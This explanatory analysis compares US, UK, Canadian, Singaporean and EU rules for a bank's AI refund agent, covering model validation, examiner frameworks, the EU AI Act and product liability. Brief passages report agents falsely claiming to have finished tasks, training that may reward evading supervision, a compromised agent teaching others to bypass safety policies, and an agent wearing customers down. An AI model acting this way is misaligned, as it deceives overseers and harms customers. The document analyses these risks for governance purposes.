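The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software (software that always applies the same fixed rules) if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A footnote separately excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Without that footnote, lawyers could argue either way about whether the refund agent is a model that the bank must validate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and a probability is a quantitative estimate produced by a statistical method. But the bank uses only the resulting reply or payment, and neither is an estimate. The footnote gives novelty as its reason, so it is not a finding that AI agents carry little risk.

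The guidance excludes the refund agent's language model because it is generative, and the agent as a whole because it is agentic. It also excludes the £500 limit in the payment tool, which is a fixed rule. If the vendor added a conventional statistical score to estimate the chance that a request is fraudulent, that score could well be a model. This result is slightly odd, because the bank's validators would then have a reason to examine the one part of the system that works like the software they already know.

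Replacing older software could have a similar effect. If a bank replaces a statistical fraud filter with an AI agent, the guidance no longer covers that job, even though the agent has more control than the filter did.

Even if the guidance covered AI agents, it would not create a strict duty to validate them. The agencies write that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in another footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. For tools that the guidance does not cover, including AI agents, they write that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls.

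The agencies also promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk that would consider banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The law firm Goodwin took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming (*OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon*, 2026). In July the request was still only planned, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA. The agencies seem not to have issued it by early December.

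### What OCC examiners may look at

The OCC acted first, on its own. On 4 November 2026 it published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. Following an executive order of that autumn, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, rather than machines that are cleverer than people. The term covers the refund agent and probably a spam filter too.

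The OCC arranges sixteen topics under six headings, which it calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the refund agent.

| Pillar | What it concerns | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Whether it may discuss fee waivers as well as pay refunds |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Money sent to a fraudster, or an honest customer misled |
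| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Payment limits, access rights and human approval |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named owner who sees the refund totals |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | A way to stop payments and a desk that can take over |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Test results, logs and internal audit |

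The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and what the OCC calls the "transfer of agency", which presumably means how far the power to decide and act passes from people to the system. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors a bank could weigh, including whether an action can be reversed, how sensitive the data are and how broad the system's permissions are.

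The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. This ranking is sensible, but it is quite different from the April guidance, in which the agencies classify software by how it works. Under that guidance, a simple rules-based program falls outside the definition of a model, however much money it can move.

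Morrison Foerster explains that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation. It may do so because AI systems change quickly, can respond differently to the same input and often depend on models that an outside company keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for an agent that issues refunds, because its average refund may be fine even if a few cause serious harm.

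The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human control. A human in the loop reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out, while a human on the loop monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. These roughly match the approver and the observer in the Mills Review. For refunds of £500 or less, somebody is on the loop only if they can see the payments in time and know how to stop them.

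According to the OCC, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on AI risk. It reasons that AI adds to risks banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. This makes practical sense because a stolen refund is a fraud loss whether an employee or an AI agent approved it, and the fraud team knows more about fraud than a new AI department would.

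The drawback is that a common cause may be hard to see. If the same language model runs the refund desk, the complaints desk and part of the lending process, one flaw could appear as three small problems in three different reports. The April guidance treats assessing model risk in aggregate as sound practice, including where several models depend on the same data or methods. The OCC says in the November framework that it is not implying any requirement to add up AI risk, though Morrison Foerster note that internal reports may include concentrations. A bank with many agents on one supplier's model would still be wise to count them.

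None of this binds banks. The OCC does not even expect them to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely, to prepare for what examiners may ask. It is the OCC's first guidance on how examiners should look into banks' use of AI, and banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

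### The state examiners' playbook

Seven weeks earlier, on 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, released a resource to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms (the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service). It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). It also covers the generative systems that the federal agencies left out of their model guidance (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

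Pape reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, though most of the very largest have national charters and answer to the OCC. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. So a state examiner could question a mid-sized state bank about its refund agent even though the federal guidance on models does not cover the agent.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore draw the line elsewhere

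CRA describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. Much of the difference comes from how each authority defines what its rules cover, particularly what kind of output the definition requires.

The UK's PRA set out its principles in a supervisory statement, SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. Its definition of a model begins much like the American one of 2011, with a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to input data, but it allows the output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. A written reply to a customer can therefore be a model's output, and a language model fits the definition fairly easily. The program around it fits less well, because a rule such as a payment limit applies no theory. The PRA partly addresses this by asking banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based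 methods that are not models.

SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to use their own internal models to calculate how much capital they need, which leaves out many smaller ones. Unlike the US guidance, it requires the bank to identify a senior manager to take overall responsibility for managing model risk. This makes at least one more named person responsible when several managers might each leave an AI agent to the others.

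Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes further in its Guideline E-23. It defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques that processes input data to generate results, and it expressly includes AI and machine learning. "Results" is much broader than "quantitative estimates" and can include a decision to pay. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

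In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) instead proposed guidelines on AI risk, so a bank would not first have to decide whether something is a model. They explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, a financial institution would keep an inventory of its AI and judge how much each use matters by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. This reliance criterion is close to the OCC's transfer of agency. MAS consulted until 31 January 2026 and proposed a twelve-month transition period after the final version, which may differ from the draft.

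| Guidance | What the output must be | Is the refund agent inside? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 | A quantitative estimate | Arguable | Withdrawn April 2026 |
| US, SR 26-2 | A quantitative estimate | No, by express exclusion | In use since April 2026, not binding |
| UK, SS1/23 | Quantitative or qualitative | Probably, at least the language model | In effect since May 2024 |
| Canada, E-23 | "Results" | Very probably | Takes effect May 2027 |
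| Singapore, MAS guidelines | No such test, as they cover AI generally | Yes, under the draft | Proposed November 2025 |

Under a broad definition, somebody has to attempt validation, record the agent in an inventory and explain to a supervisor what they could not check. Validation is no easier, because a British or Canadian validator faces the same unreadable language model and needs the same 3,000 trials.

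### Do general duties fill the gap?

Few people defend SR 11-7 as the right tool for AI agents. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models caused uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who challenges the results, but the bank has no agreed standard for a good answer.

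The article adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule in substance although the agencies called it guidance. It warns that the freedom in SR 26-2 may be similarly deceptive. This part of the argument is weaker, because the office made its finding under the Congressional Review Act, which concerns whether agencies must send their rules to Congress, and the agencies have since expressly promised not to criticise banks for departing from the guidance. But the warning about examiners seems right. They had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). By October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*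 (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

Defenders of the exclusion answer that a bank's duties don't depend on whether a particular document covers a tool. A US bank must operate safely and soundly, and its supervisor can order it to stop unsafe or unsound practices. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. She also called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future". In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body,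 likewise thinks the established frameworks for models and outside suppliers cover the right basic questions.

The defenders are right that a duty exists. A bank that gave an untested agent access to its payment system could be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice, and the footnote on AI would not excuse it. Even writers who regret the lack of guidance agree that banks must deal with the risks, as the title of Stanley's (2026) *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests.

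A general duty is less useful for everyday decisions. Validation generally happens before a model's first use, produces a document, and gives an independent employee a recognised reason to tell a colleague that the launch must wait. Under a general duty to be "safe and sound", the employee can still object, but the colleague can reply that the agent seems safe enough. The general duty tends to become specific only after an examiner has found a problem or the bank has lost money.

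The general duty also depends on supervisors being willing to use it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. If examiners must wait for a serious problem before criticising a bank, the general duty will do little about a weak refund limit. State attorneys general have meanwhile asked Congress to act. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their appeal with the federal agencies' approach.

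The exclusion therefore opens a gap in what the model guidance covers, but not in US banking supervision as a whole. The gap is also narrower than it first appears, because SR 26-2 does not bind banks even for the models it covers. Banks have lost a shared baseline for AI agents. The OCC's framework restores part of it for national banks by listing things that examiners may consider. A request for information would restore more if it led to agreed practices on testing and model updates.

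### Validating the refund agent

Suppose the bank's American arm has a national charter. No guidance calls for its validators to examine the refund agent, but its managers decide to treat the agent as a model anyway. Would that have prevented the eight fraudulent payments?

Whether validation would have caught the fraud depends on what the validators chose to test. If each trial was a single refund request, the agent might have passed all 3,000, because a request for £500 with a plausible story can look much the same from an honest customer and from a thief. The fraud becomes visible when the requests repeat, so a validator would have needed some trials in which one person makes repeated requests and others in which the requests arrive through several accounts. The design review had a better chance of catching the problem, because anyone who asked how much the agent could pay out in a day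 would have found that there was no answer.

If the bank had added a daily cap, and the fraudster had used eight accounts and wording that no tester had thought of, validation would probably have missed the fraud. Monitoring might have caught it, because a simple program that looks across all accounts can easily detect eight refunds at exactly the maximum, close together. The agencies would not count that program as a model either, because it would be deterministic rule-based software.

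The promise to waive the £300 fee needs a different kind of test. The agent used no tool to make it, so no payment limit could have stopped it. Validators would have to compare what the agent writes with the bank's terms and count how often the two conflict. They could then estimate the rate of unauthorised promises, and the bank could decide whether that rate was tolerable. Contract and agency law determine whether the bank must keep such a promise.

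An OCC examiner who used the November framework would probably care more about the agent's access to payments than about the size of the loss. The agent can make payments that are hard to recover, and those below £500 need no approval. The examiner could ask who owns the agent, what happens when the vendor changes the language model, and how quickly the bank can switch it off. A poor answer would not breach the framework, because it sets no binding requirements. The examiner would have to connect the weakness to a law or to an unsafe or unsound practice, and £4,000 is very little money for a bank of this size.

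None of this guidance imposes duties on the vendor or the company behind the language model. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they still expect the bank to understand and monitor the conventional models it buys. A bank that wants to understand and monitor its refund agent in the same way has to negotiate contract rights, such as advance notice of updates and access to the old version while it tests the new one.

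In London, if the bank uses internal models to set its capital, SS1/23 probably calls for the agent's language model to be listed in the model inventory and independently validated, with a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The same agent could be listed as a model in London but not in New York.

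## Where does the EU AI Act place an AI agent?

The EU AI Act classifies AI mainly by use, so if the bank were in Paris or Frankfurt, it would first need to know what the refund agent is for. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and, unlike the American guidance on bank models, binds firms directly. It bans a few uses of AI and attaches heavy duties to a list of high-risk ones. For most other uses, it requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with AI.

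The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For the refund agent, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The company behind the language model has separate duties.

### An AI agent is an AI system

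The word "agent" has no legal meaning in the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input what output to produce. The output must be able to affect the physical world or a virtual one, and the definition gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples. Nannini and colleagues find that an AI agent meets every element of this definition. The refund agent meets the definition because it infers from a chat and an account history whether to pay, and the payment changes a balance.

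The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, that AI agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover them. In its note *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), whose title translates "agents" as "brokers", the law firm ECIJA treats this answer as express confirmation that agents are subject to the Act.

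Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The wording gives this worry some support, because a person has to act on a prediction or recommendation, whereas a payment is itself an act. But the definition's list of outputs contains only examples, and paying a refund is a decision that the agent also carries out, so a court would probably have little trouble finding that the definition covers it.

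The number of AI systems can be harder to determine. Nannini and colleagues think that an agent and the three specialised agents it passes work to could count as one system or four, depending on whether anyone markets the three separately. This number affects how many assessments the Act requires.

### The model has its own rules

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law in training and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, test it against attack, report serious incidents and keep it secure. This category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and others that the European Commission designates. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in its designation. A model's ability to act can therefore change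 its legal class, but it does not by itself change the class of an agent built on the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on AI models since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

A vendor that adapts a model for bank customers is unlikely to take over these duties. Non-binding Commission guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the vendor would need more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than it would use to train the model on bank charges.

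### Forbidden and high-risk uses

The Commission considers two of the practices forbidden by Article 5 particularly relevant to AI agents: harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. A vendor that rewarded a bank's refund agent for keeping refunds low might, without intending to, produce an agent that wears down confused customers until they drop valid claims. Both prohibitions concern significant harm, so one lost refund would probably not breach them. Fines for forbidden practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

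An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I, as many medical devices do. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The listed uses include recruitment and assessing whether individuals are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

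Refunding bank charges is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. A survey of common types of agent by Nannini and colleagues places customer-service agents that process refunds under the transparency rules, unless a firm integrates them into credit or insurance decisions.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as credit scoring does. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a firm cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human approver.

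### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply.

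A notice at the top of a chat window is enough for a simple chatbot. But an agent may also email a shopkeeper about a disputed charge or change someone else's account. Nannini and colleagues argue that transparency must then extend to everyone whose interests the agent affects. That would be good practice, but it goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which concerns people who interact with the system or encounter its content. An account holder does neither if the agent corrects the account without telling them.

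### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. The recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay.

| Date | What starts to apply |
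|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules on models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August; new bans on AI-generated sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
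| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I systems |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

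A further rule matters a great deal for AI agents. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the design changes significantly. According to the recitals, a single unit is enough, and the provider may go on selling others of the same type and model. A vendor that sold one credit agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, provided that it left the design alone. (Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

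Vendors usually replace the language model in their agents every few months, and a new model may well count as a significant design change. The exemption could therefore give vendors a reason to keep an older model that is easier to deceive.

A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, only the standard on quality management had completed its public consultation, and the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. The drafts did not cover agents that delegate to other agents, build up memory between sessions, or find new tools for themselves.

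### One agent, many purposes

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This works well for a program that scores loan applications, because it can do little else. An AI agent with access to email, documents and a customer database could summarise a meeting and then rank job applicants. The first use would carry light duties at most, while the second is high-risk, even though the software is the same.

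Nannini and colleagues see two options for a company that sells such a general agent. The company can prohibit high-risk uses in the contract and block them technically, or it can build the agent to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a vendor presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its intended purpose and the system would be high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the vendor's examples or advertising promoted it. For example, if the vendor of the refund agent advertised on its website that the agent could "handle every customer decision", the agent might be high-risk even if no bank had used it for lending.

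This approach stops vendors from advertising a use and disclaiming it in the small print. Its weakness is that almost any capable agent can assess a loan application if someone pastes one into the chat. Most vendors will probably respond by adding exclusions everywhere, and classification will depend heavily on how carefully they write them. A technical block on credit data would protect customers better than any wording.

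The guidelines are not binding. The Commission missed the law's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them and published the draft in May. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### How a bank can become a provider

A bank can also change an agent's class, and with it the bank's own role. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it

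- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market,
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Putting the bank's logo on the refund agent does not meet the first condition, because the agent is not high-risk. The bank could easily meet the third by accident. A manager might add a sentence to the agent's instructions allowing it to also approve overdrafts of up to £1,000 for customers who seem able to repay. That sentence would make the bank the provider of a high-risk system. Once the duties apply, the bank would need a risk management process, technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies.

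The bank would depend on the vendor for much of this. The Omnibus lists what the vendor, as the original provider, must then supply, including technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the vendor does not have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Any sensible vendor will now specify this. The bank would then have all the provider's duties for a system it cannot fully inspect. This is a fit gap, not an allocation gap, because the law clearly identifies who is responsible. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

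### Three ways an agent can change

The second condition in Article 25 depends on what counts as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines it as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an AI agent.

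*Foreseen adaptation* is not a substantial modification. An agent may choose between documented tools, look up the bank's current terms or take account of a customer's recent messages. If the provider tested for such behaviour and described it, the agent is working as designed.

Learning after deployment may take an agent outside its original assessment. If the vendor retrains the agent each month on its own past decisions, the later versions differ from the one the vendor assessed. Article 43(4) allows a provider to plan such changes, but only at the time of the first assessment.

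*Drift in behaviour* is the hardest to classify. An agent with a lasting memory may come to treat certain customers differently, or may combine two permitted tools to do something nobody had considered. No one has released an update, so there is no obvious moment to ask whether the system has changed. The Commission's general guide to EU product law (the *Blue Guide*) has a test for software updates, but it assumes a distinct change and a product that someone supplies again. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

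To make drift measurable, they propose that the provider save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the results of the first assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference passes a set limit.

Replacing the language model, as Anthropic did with Claudius, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. A provider could state in its first assessment that it expects to replace the model, but it could hardly predict how a model that does not yet exist will behave. A replacement that noticeably changes which customers get credit should probably count as a substantial modification, even if the provider said in that assessment that it expected to make it.

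### Could a credit agent meet the high-risk duties?

Suppose that the bank does want an agent to decide on overdrafts, and that the vendor designs one for the purpose.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. A program that scores one application at a time is simple to stop. But if an employee stops an agent halfway through a task, it may have approved an overdraft without sending the terms or setting the limit. Reaching a safe state then means finishing or reversing those steps, so the vendor has to design a safe state for each stage of the task. Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the steps that depend on the disputed one.

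They also doubt that instructions alone can keep an agent under oversight. Its training text contains many examples of people evading supervision, and later training may have accidentally rewarded evasion. The controls should therefore be outside the model, like the payment limit in the refund tool, and someone has to use them. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for failures no one in that position could have prevented.

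Article 14 requires human oversight that is appropriate and proportionate, so a bank does not need an employee to approve every loan. It might let the agent grant small overdrafts alone and have an employee review refusals.

Under Article 12, the system must record events automatically so that others can trace what it did. It is easy to record each tool call, but harder to record why the agent dropped one plan for another or which fact from the third step influenced the seventh. Nannini and colleagues judge that none of the popular software kits for building agents produces a sufficient trail. They also cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. The logs should therefore come from the bank's own systems, such as the ledger that shows whether an overdraft limit changed, as well as from the agent's account.

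Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and report serious incidents. It can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing rules on the internal governance of financial firms. It must also tell customers that it uses the system in decisions about them. It must generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, notes in its advice to developers. Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it uses AI to evaluate creditworthiness.

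None of these duties looks impossible for a carefully built agent. Nannini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift in their behaviour cannot currently comply. A provider that cannot tell when an agent has left the range of behaviour it assessed cannot show that the agent is still accurate, robust and under oversight. They add that the range is enormous. An agent that chooses among *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* different paths. With five tools and ten steps, this gives

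5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

The 3,000 trials from the discussion of model validation would cover at most 0.03% of these paths.

The conclusion is sound but narrower than it first appears. Most of those paths would never occur, and the Act does not require a provider to test every one. The conclusion also depends on the drift being untraceable. An agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and no memory between customers has little room to drift, and a vendor could record what it does. The argument does apply to agents that accumulate memory and find their own tools, and it may be a good reason to keep them away from lending.

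Since the Omnibus, the requirements do not bind new high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, although Nannini and colleagues describe them as already binding. Until then, the Act does not stop a vendor from selling a credit agent that fails all of these tests.

### Agents from several providers

A bank may buy one agent to check identity, another to verify income and a third to decide on overdrafts, each from a different vendor. If the income agent cannot read a self-employed customer's tax return, it may report "income not verified". The decision agent may then treat this as no income and refuse the overdraft without good reason, even though each agent worked roughly as its vendor designed it to.

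Splitting the work in this way does not avoid the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing such complex and agentic systems as a whole. Cuatrecasas, also a law firm, adds that the exemptions in Article 6(3) do not apply when the joint outputs materially influence a decision. The income agent would therefore be part of a high-risk system even if it only read documents.

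It is less clear who must answer for the combined system. It could be the vendor of the decision agent, or the bank, which combined the three agents and put the result into service. If the bank did so under its own name, it would look very much like the provider. Each vendor can point out that its own agent worked. This leaves an allocation gap, at least until the Commission's guidelines on Article 25 appear.

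Contracts can narrow this gap. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The rule exempts most free and open-source components, and it can work only if the parties know each other. If an agent finds a currency converter in an online directory and connects to it mid-task, there is no agreement, and the operator may not know that the converter is being used in a lending decision. Nannini and colleagues find that the Act provides no way to compel such operators to cooperate.

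Testing each agent separately also misses some failures. In one reported experiment, a compromised agent used ordinary messages to teach other agents to bypass their safety policies. Where relevant, the Act requires providers to monitor how a high-risk system interacts with other AI systems, but a vendor can see only its own agent's side of an exchange.

### Covered, but is the Act ready?

The argument that the Act already covers AI agents rests on how it defines AI. The definition describes what a system does, so that lawmakers would not have to amend the Act for each new technique. An agent that screens job applicants has the same power over them as an older program did, so the same duties should apply. A separate category would also lead to disputes about which systems count as agents, and the European Commission concedes that the boundary is blurred.

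Critics reply that knowing the definition is not enough to know how to comply. Nannini and colleagues quote a report in which the Future Society, a non-profit organisation, predicts that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The Commission describes its thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

Even the Omnibus mentions agents only once in its operative text, in a list of codes for the technologies that outside assessors are qualified to examine. The last code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including "Agentic AI". This code matters little to a bank, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessment, and the provider of a credit agent assesses its own product.

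Both sides are largely right because they address different questions. The Act's definition leaves no real gap in scope. Providers face difficulties later, when they have to specify one purpose for a flexible tool, notice drift, or get help from a supplier they have never met. More guidance could resolve some of these difficulties before December 2027.

The Act classifies AI systems by area of use, and guidance cannot change that. An agent that drafts a ranking of job applicants for a manager may be high-risk, while an agent that only handles refunds is not, even if it can send thousands of payments without approval. The OCC's framework for examiners emphasizes what a system has authority to do, which suggests nearly the opposite order of risk. The EU's approach makes sense for a law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves the control of payments to other rules.

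### From refunds to credit

| | Agent decides on refunds | Same agent decides on credit |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Not high-risk | High-risk under Annex III |
| Telling customers that it is AI | Required since August 2026 | Required since August 2026 |
| Assessment before sale | None under the Act | Provider's own assessment, with technical documents |
| Human oversight | The bank's choice | Required |
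| Automatic logs | The bank's choice | Required, and kept for at least six months |
| Start of the high-risk duties | Never | December 2027, unless an older design is exempt |

For refunds, the vendor must make sure customers know they are chatting with AI, and that machines can detect the generated text where the marking rule applies. The bank and the vendor must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. These duties would not have prevented the eight fraudulent payments. The Act does not require a cap on total refunds, or even the £500 limit, and losing £4,000 to a fraudster does not breach it. Nor does the promise to waive a £300 fee, as long as the customer knew the promise came from an AI system.

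Other EU laws address the problem more directly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires the bank to manage the risks of its technology and its technology suppliers. Data protection law also applies, because the agent reads account records. In February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on AI agents. Nannini and colleagues summarise its rule of thumb that, without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals. The refund agent combines all three when it handles refunds below £500.

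If the bank adds overdrafts to the agent's tasks, the AI Act imposes far stricter requirements. The agent would have to keep proper logs, and a competent employee would have to be able to stop it. Someone would also have to assess the risk that a customer could persuade it to grant a loan. That assessment might also reveal that refunds have no cap.

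## Is an AI agent a product, and who pays when it is defective?

Breaking the EU AI Act can lead to a fine, but the fine does not go to the person who suffered the loss. To claim compensation, that person must rely on a contract or on tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. Product liability is often the most convenient part of tort law to use, because the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

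If the brakes on a new bicycle fail and the rider breaks an arm, she must prove that the bicycle was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer then owes compensation even if it designed and tested the bicycle carefully, which is why lawyers call this liability strict. If the refund agent is a product, its vendor could be liable in the same way. Whether that helps the bank depends on the kind of loss it has suffered.

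### Software counts as a product in the EU

The EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, covered movable goods and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software sold on its own. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces it and includes software in the definition of a product. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. The refund agent is therefore a product, even though the bank only rents it over the internet.

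The agent's low risk class under the AI Act doesn't matter here. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that the new liability rules are more relevant than the AI Act for small firms that build software. This probably applies to the refund agent's vendor too.

Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. This distinction could be hard to apply to AI agents, because much of what they produce is text. A wrong answer about tax looks like information, while erasing a file is something the software does. Courts will have to decide whether a harmful chat message counts as information or as something the software did.

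The Directive governs products that reach the market, or first go into commercial use, after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.) The 1985 rules continue to govern older products, but a substantially modified product counts as new. A vendor that supplied an agent in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if it substantially modified the agent in March 2027.

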